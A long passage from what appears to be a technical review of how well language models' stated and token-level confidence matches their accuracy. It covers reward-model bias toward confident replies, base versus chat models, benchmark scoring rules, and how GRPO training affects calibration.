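Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They asked five models to answer questions from eight sets, covering arithmetic, common sense, law and other subjects, and to state their confidence in each answer. Most of the stated confidence levels were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The researchers suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence.

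| Model | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

GPT-4 was much better calibrated than the other models, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.627, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Better prompts lowered expected calibration error (ECE) more than they improved this separation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right when it reasoned step by step, and it gave 100% confidence to every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but because its confidence never varied, it carried no information about which answers were wrong.

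If a model writes 100% as its confidence in every answer, a correction can only replace that number with the model's overall accuracy. This makes the failure harder to repair than the sharpening in Anthropic's RLHF models.

Repeated sampling worked better: when Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each GSM8K problem five times and measured how often the answers agreed, AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927. Agreement between the answers therefore contained information about the model's mistakes that its stated confidence did not. They also found that methods with access to the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.605 compared with 0.522.

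These results are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than sampled probability and still be poor.

### Newer models

Hard questions still produce large calibration errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions written by subject experts, and its leaderboard lists each model's calibration error, based on the confidence the model states. In August 2025 the errors of the 33 listed models ranged from 34 to 89 percentage points. These errors are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The organisers also accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, so accuracy was low by design, at most 25%, and calibration should be better on ordinary questions.

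Michael and colleagues tested how much difficulty matters. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. They were also overconfident when judging supplied answers, half of which were deliberately false. (Models can be overconfident about their own answers in particular, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.)

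To vary difficulty alone, the team asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. They computed the true chance from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the average stated chance was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models' confidence rose with the true chance, but by too little. The five models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. They also rounded less often to a multiple of 5%.

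The best recent models no longer report high confidence in every answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence and was more accurate when it reported higher confidence.

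The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, but accuracy alone doesn't explain these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. It scored better than the 0.143 it would have received for stating 82.7% every time, so its confidence must have helped to identify its mistakes. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and its stated confidence was nearly always either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

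The differences between developers persist in newer models. Sánchez (2026, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*) gave six models 41 financial research tasks, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of its answers were correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers. Its confidence in those 97 averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were correct. The test was small, and Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

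Small models are still poor at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It also reports that entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its token probabilities, separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does.

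*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity can contain a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy that is better than the confidence it states. The direction that encoded this estimate was almost unrelated to the one that controlled stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. When the researchers used the estimate to adjust what the model wrote, calibration improved.

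Stated confidence is an adequate substitute for the probabilities a model assigns to its answers in some chat models and useless in others, and a user can't tell from the number alone whether to trust it. A developer would need to test each model on questions like the ones it will face.

### Why a reward model might favour certainty

Leng, Huang and colleagues propose in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reinforcement learning teaches models to express too much confidence because reward models give higher scores to replies that express more of it.

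One study first compared two open models before and after preference training, a Llama 3 8B model trained with PPO and Tulu 2 7B trained with DPO. The models answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. After preference training, they mostly gave scores near the top of the scale, whereas before it they had used a wider range.

The team then tested the reward models directly. They took about 3,000 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one reply in each pair is preferred and the other is rejected. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each reply, with a random high score from 7 to 10 or a random low score from 0 to 3. In two of the tests, the reward model compared two copies of the same reply that differed only in this line.

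The table gives percentages calculated from their counts. ArmoRM and the Llama 3 model are separate reward models, and the team later used the Llama 3 one for training. For Tulu 2 DPO, the implicit reward is the change in an answer's probability during training.

| Test | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence line: chose the preferred reply | 92% | 83% | 75% |
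| Two copies of the preferred reply: chose high confidence | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Two copies of the rejected reply: chose high confidence | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Preferred reply with low confidence, rejected reply with high: chose the rejected reply | 59% | 52% | 36% |

The added line strongly affected the two separate reward models. ArmoRM usually scored the better reply higher, but adding a high confidence score to the worse one reversed that ranking in most pairs. A well-designed reward would score a bad reply higher when it came with low confidence, but all three scored it higher when it came with high confidence. Not all the rejected replies were factually wrong, since the replies in a pair can also differ in tone or length, but the bias towards high confidence hardly depended on a reply's quality.

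### Two corrected versions of PPO

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. PPO-M corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. For each pair, the team adds a high score $h$ and a low score $l$ to both replies and trains the reward model $R$ to reduce

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of a good reply and lowers the score of a bad one. After this training, the Llama 3 reward model chose high confidence on rejected replies 38% of the time instead of 94%, and it was still about as good at recognising the preferred reply.

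PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during PPO. It removes the confidence line, obtains a score $\hat r$ for the reply itself, and calculates

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. A reply that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the model stated 90% and 1.2 if it stated 10%. A reply that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and +0.8 at 10%.

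Neither method requires correct answers, so both are easy to add to RLHF. But they train a model to predict whether the reward model will score its reply highly, rather than whether the reply is true. PPO-C also gives no incentive to state an intermediate confidence. Its reward changes linearly with $s$, so a model that predicts its reply will score even slightly above average maximizes its expected reward by stating 100%. A reward based on the Brier score would avoid this problem, and later work on reasoning models adopted that approach.

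The team trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 20,000 prompts and tested them on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table averages the 12 results for each version. "PPO with confidence prompts" uses the uncorrected reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn training prompts include a request for the model's confidence. Ordinary PPO training includes no such requests.

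| Version | Llama ECE | Llama accuracy | Llama AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral accuracy | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.387 | 54.9% | 0.560 | 0.369 | 58.5% | 0.560 |
| PPO | 0.355 | 59.2% | 0.562 | 0.369 | 59.5% | 0.548 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.403 | 58.8% | 0.522 | 0.373 | 59.6% | 0.545 |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 60.2% | 0.564 | 0.299 | 59.6% | 0.559 |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 59.7% | 0.558 | 0.324 | 59.7% | 0.568 |

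Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than instruction tuning alone. Their own results for Llama mostly show the reverse, since PPO lowered ECE in nine of the 12 tests. For Mistral, PPO raised ECE in eight tests, usually by very little.

PPO did raise average stated confidence, however, from 93.6% to 94.7% for Llama and from 95.4% to 96.4% for Mistral. These figures assume that the models are overconfident at every confidence level, in which case average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. Llama's ECE fell because its accuracy improved by more than its confidence. Both models were very overconfident before any reinforcement learning, so the reward model can't have caused most of their overconfidence.

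The version with confidence prompts is a better test of the proposed mechanism, because the reward model can give higher rewards to high confidence scores only if the model writes them during training. By the same calculation, Llama's average confidence rose to 99.2% and its AUROC fell almost to chance, as expected if the reward is biased. But Mistral's average confidence rose only to 96.9%, so the effect seems to vary with the model and its reward model.

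Compared with ordinary PPO, both corrections clearly reduced ECE without lowering average accuracy, and scores on two tests of general chat ability changed little. But AUROC remained near 0.56, so the corrected models mostly stated lower confidence, and that confidence was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A version of the first correction for DPO improved both measures on Mistral, reducing average ECE from 0.362 to 0.224 and raising AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633.

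### Stated confidence and letter probabilities

This mechanism helps explain why chat models overstate their confidence, but it may not explain the letter probabilities in GPT-4's calibration plot. Leng and colleagues measured only stated confidence, and the reward models in their tests were reacting to a written confidence score, which an answer consisting of the letter B does not contain.

In the formula for the best model under RLHF, a bonus for a confident tone cancels out if A, B, C and D all receive it equally. Only a reward that differs between the letters can sharpen the distribution, and a preference for confident language doesn't create that difference by itself.

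Training a model to sound certain might also change how it spreads probability over answers, but these experiments did not test that. Stated overconfidence can also arise without reinforcement learning. Vicuna was trained without it and was still badly overconfident in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, possibly because of the conversations it was trained on.

A direct test for GPT-4 would compare the scores its reward model gives to each of the four answer letters alone on each MMLU question. OpenAI has not released that reward model.

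## Later base models compared with their chat versions

Post-training has also worsened calibration in newer models. The closest repeat of OpenAI's test was published by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in June 2026. It compared six open models with their base versions on MMLU. The base version was better calibrated in all six cases, but the gap varied sevenfold between models.

### Six models with and without a chat template

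The team chose a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1 (Meta), Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Gemma 3 (Google) families. They gave the base and post-trained versions the same plain-text prompt, then tested the post-trained version again inside its chat template. They argue that earlier studies had tested chat models only in the chat format.

The plain prompt ends with "Answer:". The template version puts the question in the user's turn and starts the assistant's turn with "Answer:", which keeps the model from opening with a word such as "Certainly". With both prompts, the researchers read the probabilities of the four letters. The table shows ECE, with accuracy in parentheses.

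| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 (63%) | 0.118 (69%) | 0.167 (69%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 (74%) | 0.080 (79%) | 0.109 (79%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 (68%) | 0.240 (70%) | 0.242 (73%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 (81%) | 0.113 (82%) | 0.137 (83%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 (49%) | 0.384 (57%) | 0.421 (58%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 (73%) | 0.223 (74%) | 0.245 (74%) |

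On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively, so an increase in wrong answers can't explain the loss of calibration.

In the Llama 3.1 models, the template mattered about as much as post-training, although its average effect across models was small. In the 8B model, post-training added 5.1 points and the template added 4.9. In the 70B model, the template added 2.9 points and post-training added 2.2. This matters for GPT-4 because OpenAI did not disclose whether it used a template for the post-trained model. A template could explain about half of the difference between OpenAI's two panels if GPT-4 resembled Llama 3.1, but would explain little of it if GPT-4 resembled Qwen3 or Gemma 3.

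Part of the template's effect may also come from the wording. The plain prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the template version instructs the model to answer one.

### Which scoring the numbers fit

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their method as four-option scoring, the kind OpenAI used, but their results look as if they came from top-answer scoring. For a model with accuracy $a$, overconfidence alone can produce an ECE of at most $(1-a)/2$ under four-option scoring and $1-a$ under top-answer scoring. The table compares both limits with the errors measured in the chat template.

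| Model | Four-option limit | Top-answer limit | Reported ECE | Share of top-answer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.154 | 0.309 | 0.167 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.104 | 0.207 | 0.109 | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.135 | 0.270 | 0.242 | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.137 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.209 | 0.419 | 0.421 | 101% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.128 | 0.255 | 0.245 | 96% |

All six errors are above the four-option limit, but this is not proof by itself, because a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence can also exceed it. The Brier score for Gemma 3 4B is stronger evidence. With four-option scoring, a question the model gets wrong adds at most 0.5 to the average, and one it gets right adds at most 0.1875, so a model with 58% accuracy can't score above 0.32. The reported score of 0.416 is too high for four-option scoring, but very close to the 0.419 that a model that was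 always 100% confident would get with top-answer scoring.

The table therefore almost certainly uses top-answer scoring, so its numbers should not be compared with GPT-4's 0.007 and 0.074. It can still be used to compare each model with its own base version.

Llama 3.1 70B has a much lower ECE than the 8B model, but the last column shows that both are at just over half of the limit for their accuracy. The pattern is similar in the other two families. The larger models have lower ECE mainly because they make fewer mistakes, and overconfidence relative to the limit differs mostly between families. Both Gemma models give nearly 100% confidence to almost all their answers.

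### How many questions?

The accuracies suggest a small sample. Fifteen of the 18 are exact multiples of 1/285, as they would be if the test used five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With 285 questions, the change in Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 68.77% to 69.12% with the template would be a difference of one question.

A small sample also inflates ECE. With 285 questions, ten bins and a typical spread of confidence, a perfectly calibrated model with about 70% accuracy would have a top-answer ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance. The base models scored between 0.040 and 0.103, so most of them may be close to perfectly calibrated. Chance could also explain the small rise in Llama 3.1 70B's ECE before the template was added, but not the errors of the Qwen and Gemma chat models.

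*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger evaluation, reports similar values for chat models, with an MMLU calibration error of 0.107 for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and 0.257 for Qwen2.5 7B, an earlier Qwen model. The Llama figure is close to the 0.118 that Llama scored with plain text.

### An answer in the model's own turn

To find out why the template matters, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a second experiment. They showed a model a question with one of the four options as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the user's turn or in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it. They repeated this for all four options and measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a stated percentage and a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

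The table gives averages over the six models. These errors do count all four options, since the model rated each one separately.

| Measure of confidence | ECE, base model | ECE, answer in user's turn | ECE, answer in own turn | Extra confidence in own turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.190 | 0.288 | 15.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.429 | 0.608 | 18.1 points |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.501 | 26.8 points |

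Confidence was higher in the model's own turn for every model and every measure, though by only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages. The researchers call this "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would produce the opposite effect.

The researchers recommend moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence. This takes no extra effort and helps, but the results are still poor. Each question has four options and only one is correct, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, when the answer was in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% when it was in the model's own turn.

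The same bias appeared on school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options. It also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was between 7.6 and 22.2 points more confident in answers placed in its own turn. The team had no base version of GPT-5.2 to test, so it could not measure what post-training did to the model.

Two features of the design weaken the explanation. For stated percentages and phrases, the prompts asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the wording changed along with the turn. The researchers also supplied every answer, including three wrong ones per question that the model might never have chosen. The experiment measures how a model rates an answer attributed to it, whereas the letter probabilities in the first experiment come before any answer exists. Ownership bias may therefore have little to do with the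 2.7 points that the template added in the first experiment.

### Questions without answer options

OpenAI's figure covered only questions with four supplied answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and chat models on open-ended questions from two sets of mathematics problems, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models. They put five solved examples in each prompt and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer.

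Base models that answered directly were well calibrated for both phrases and sentences. Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. So the difference OpenAI found also exists when a model has to produce the answer itself and calibration is measured by its behaviour over repeated attempts.

Mistral 7B and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. This fits the team's theory, but the comparison covers only one base model, and the Alpaca experiments show that supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration.

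Step-by-step reasoning damaged calibration even in base models, making them underconfident on the mathematics problems. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at every problem, and its errors are scattered over many wrong answers. The most common answer is then right almost every time, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier mathematics set and overconfident on the harder one.

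Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their idea that calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answer in advance. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to give final answers immediately, each as often as the full model would eventually give it. Where the add-on learned this easily, the base model tended to be well calibrated. Most of the failures involved step-by-step reasoning.

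Among base models that answered directly, they found no link between accuracy and calibration.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

For open-ended questions, Tan and colleagues used a different measure of confidence: the average probability of the tokens in an answer. On TriviaQA, the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2 were all worse calibrated than their base versions. Olmo 2's developers released versions from several stages of training, and every kind of post-training worsened the model's calibration.

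They then took each chat model's answer, fed it to the base model and used the base model's probabilities as the confidence. Each cell in the table gives the ECE with the chat model's own probabilities, followed by the ECE with the base model's.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 → 0.031 | 0.453 → 0.246 | 0.107 → 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 → 0.112 | 0.556 → 0.316 | 0.257 → 0.039 |
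| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 → 0.027 | 0.440 → 0.230 | 0.247 → 0.047 |

The base model's probabilities were better than the chat version's in every case. But they were still off by 23 to 32 points on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, so they are not a reliable standard everywhere.

Part of that error may come from averaging token probabilities, which makes confidence look too high whenever the uncertainty is concentrated in one token. For example, if an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 100% and 100%, the average is 83%, but the model would produce that exact answer only half the time. This may explain why these results are less favourable to base models than the sampling results of Nakkiran and colleagues.

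*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing a chat model with a calibrated base model can sometimes reveal that the chat model is miscalibrated, before anyone has checked an answer. In the paper's example, one forecaster is known to be calibrated and always gives a 50% chance that an investment will double. Another gives 10% in half the cases and 70% in the other half, which averages 40%. Because the first is calibrated, the true overall rate is 50%, so the second must be miscalibrated.

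The method changes the second set of forecasts just enough to remove the contradiction. In tests on three families of 8-billion-parameter models and three common multiple-choice benchmarks, it cut the chat models' expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 40%. Its guarantee depends on the base model being at least close to calibrated.

### Can chat models still tell right from wrong?

A chat model with inflated probabilities can still assign higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested this in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, using 14 chat models and five multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter, which is top-answer scoring.

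Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models. But discrimination improved strongly with accuracy (correlation 0.83). AUROC was 0.518 for Falcon 7B (barely better than chance), 0.712 for Llama 3 8B, 0.817 for Llama 3 70B and 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo. One exception was SOLAR 10.7B, which answered 67% of the questions correctly, more than Llama 3 8B, but had an AUROC of only 0.599.

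Plaut and colleagues also showed that a chat model's probabilities can be useful even when they are not calibrated. They awarded one point for a right answer, took away two for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining to answer. They used 20 questions with known answers to pick a probability below which each model should decline. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2.

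The researchers conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty without erasing it. Their data show that capable chat models have much of this information, but not how much was lost, because the study included no base models.

*Mapping from Meaning*, from October 2025, compares the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The researchers sampled 12 answers per question at a temperature of 0.6, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and tested whether less variation predicted a correct answer. The paper calls the result calibration, but it uses AUROC, which measures discrimination.

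| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, one wording | 0.875 | 0.778 |
| Chat, one wording | 0.792 | 0.681 |
| Base, six wordings | 0.881 | 0.779 |
| Chat, six wordings | 0.836 | 0.731 |

The chat version was worse than the base model at separating right answers from wrong ones. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of the question closed about half of this gap but barely changed the base model's performance, so the chat model's answers evidently depended more on the exact wording.

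Some of the loss in discrimination may come from taking only 12 samples, which are too few to rank very confident answers if post-training sharpened the distribution. Paraphrasing would help in that case too, by making the answers vary again. The comparison therefore suggests that post-training reduced Llama 2's discrimination, but it doesn't show how much of the loss was in the model itself rather than due to the small number of samples.

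### What the laboratories have published since

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a second before-and-after calibration plot between 2023 and late 2026. The main evidence is Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's review of nine reports, which found no calibration results. Only five of the nine reports cover models from these three companies, so the companies could have published a plot for a model that the review did not cover.

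The companies do publish related measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports accuracy and hallucination rates on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. GPT-4.5 had an accuracy of 78% and a hallucination rate of 19%, compared with 28% and 52% for GPT-4o. Hallucination rates measure how often a model invents an answer, but not whether it was less confident when it did. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF after pre-training, so it could have compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, as it did for GPT-4.

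Outsiders can test GPT-4's chat version but not its base model. When Plaut and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's interface supplied token probabilities but not logits. This matters little for calibration, because the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant. With the probabilities of all four answer letters, an outsider can draw a calibration plot and fit a temperature. If the interface hides the probabilities, an outsider can estimate them by repeated sampling, which takes many queries per question.

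Researchers can measure how well calibrated a closed chat model is, but without its base model they can't tell how much of the error came from post-training. Comparing an older chat model with a newer one doesn't solve this, because the base model may also have changed. Nori and colleagues could compare GPT-4's base and chat versions only because they had access to the base model.

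## Training on right-or-wrong rewards in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Developers train such models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GPT-4's reward came mostly from a model of human preferences, which can score a confident tone highly whether or not the answer is right. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't have that bias, but it still pushes a model towards certainty.

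### Why a correct reward still sharpens

The calibrated model in the earlier example gives options A to D probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. It scores 0.42 points on average by sampling its answers and 0.60 by always choosing A.

The push towards A begins at once. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability the model gives to option $i$, $p_i$ the share of such questions on which that option is right, and $J$ the average reward. The effect of raising the option's logit $z_i$ is

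$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(p_i - J), \qquad J = \sum_j \pi_j p_j$$

For the calibrated model, $J$ is 0.42. Option A is right more often than that, so reward training raises its logit and lowers the other three, which are right less often. With cross-entropy, the push on each logit is $p_i - \pi_i$, which is zero for a calibrated model, so next-token training would leave these probabilities unchanged. Reward training keeps changing them until A has nearly 100%.

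Certainty is harmful only on questions the model can't work out, where it becomes as certain as it is on questions it learns to answer reliably.

### No credit for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks also give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that under this rule a model always does best by guessing. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

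Their argument is about how developers compare and select models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applies it to training, where under a right-or-wrong reward a model gets the same score for declining to answer as for making a mistake.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many mistakes.

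A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a mistake costs $L$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average. This is better than the zero points for declining only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, it is therefore worth answering only when the model's confidence is above 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty for mistakes but decline when the penalty is high.

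### Four frontier models under stated penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first without a scoring rule and then with one. The rule, stated in the prompt, gave partial credit for declining to answer instead of penalizing wrong answers. For example, 75% of a point for declining is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer.

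The table shows the results without a rule, then the score at a penalty of 1, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
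| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule helped every model at a penalty of 1. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although under the rule a question was worth answering only if the chance of being right was above 75%.

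Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. It could also be a failure to apply the rule, since a model that correctly estimated a 60% chance of being right might answer anyway. The test recorded whether a model answered, not how confident it was. With one exception, the models declined more often as the credit for declining rose, so they responded to the rule, but not enough. The team didn't test any base models, so the results don't show how much of the problem came from reward training.

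The models could also avoid some mistakes by checking whether their own answers agreed. In a second version of the test, each model answered twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. With the rule stated, this raised GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.18 to 0.30. With no rule stated, it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who reports only accuracy would have a reason not to use this method.

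### What GRPO does to confidence

Many developers and researchers train reasoning models with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73.

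GRPO's advantage formula doesn't include the model's confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a sound solution. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so GRPO doesn't directly correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its extended thinking mode switched off. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also report positive calibration error (PCE), the part of ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table shows their results averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

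| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that GRPO degrades calibration, but the result depends on the measure. ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence because accuracy rose by 11 points. PCE rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. Discrimination declined most consistently, with AUROC falling for both.

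Some of these numbers are inconsistent. By the printed definition, PCE can't be larger than ECE, but after GRPO, PCE was 0.362 and ECE was 0.248. The team may have averaged PCE over only the overconfident answers. ECE also can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school competition, the trained model was right 42.5% of the time, so average confidence above 98% would make its ECE at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.370. The rise in confidence from 0.88 to 0.98 probably comes from a different measure than the one in the table, so it is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

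### Tracing the loss to the advantage

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones to the same question. They calculated AUROC separately for each question, using an answer's average log-probability per token as its confidence, and called this measure AUC. When they trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO, accuracy rose while AUC gradually fell.

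They trace the decline to the way GRPO computes its advantage. If the division by the standard deviation is left out, GRPO's gradient is the same as the gradient for maximising this quantity, averaged over pairs of answers:

$$(\ell_1 - \ell_2)(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\ell$ is an answer's average log-probability per token. For a pair with one right and one wrong answer, the product is the margin by which the right answer leads. GRPO in effect maximises the average margin, so a large gain on one pair can outweigh a loss on another. Suppose two pairs have margins of 2 and 0.1, so both are ranked correctly. If training changes the margins to 5 and −0.5, their sum rises from 2.1 to 4.5, but the second pair is now ranked wrongly and AUC falls from 1 to 0.5.

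Their alternative, calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO), minimises a different function of the margin $t$:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

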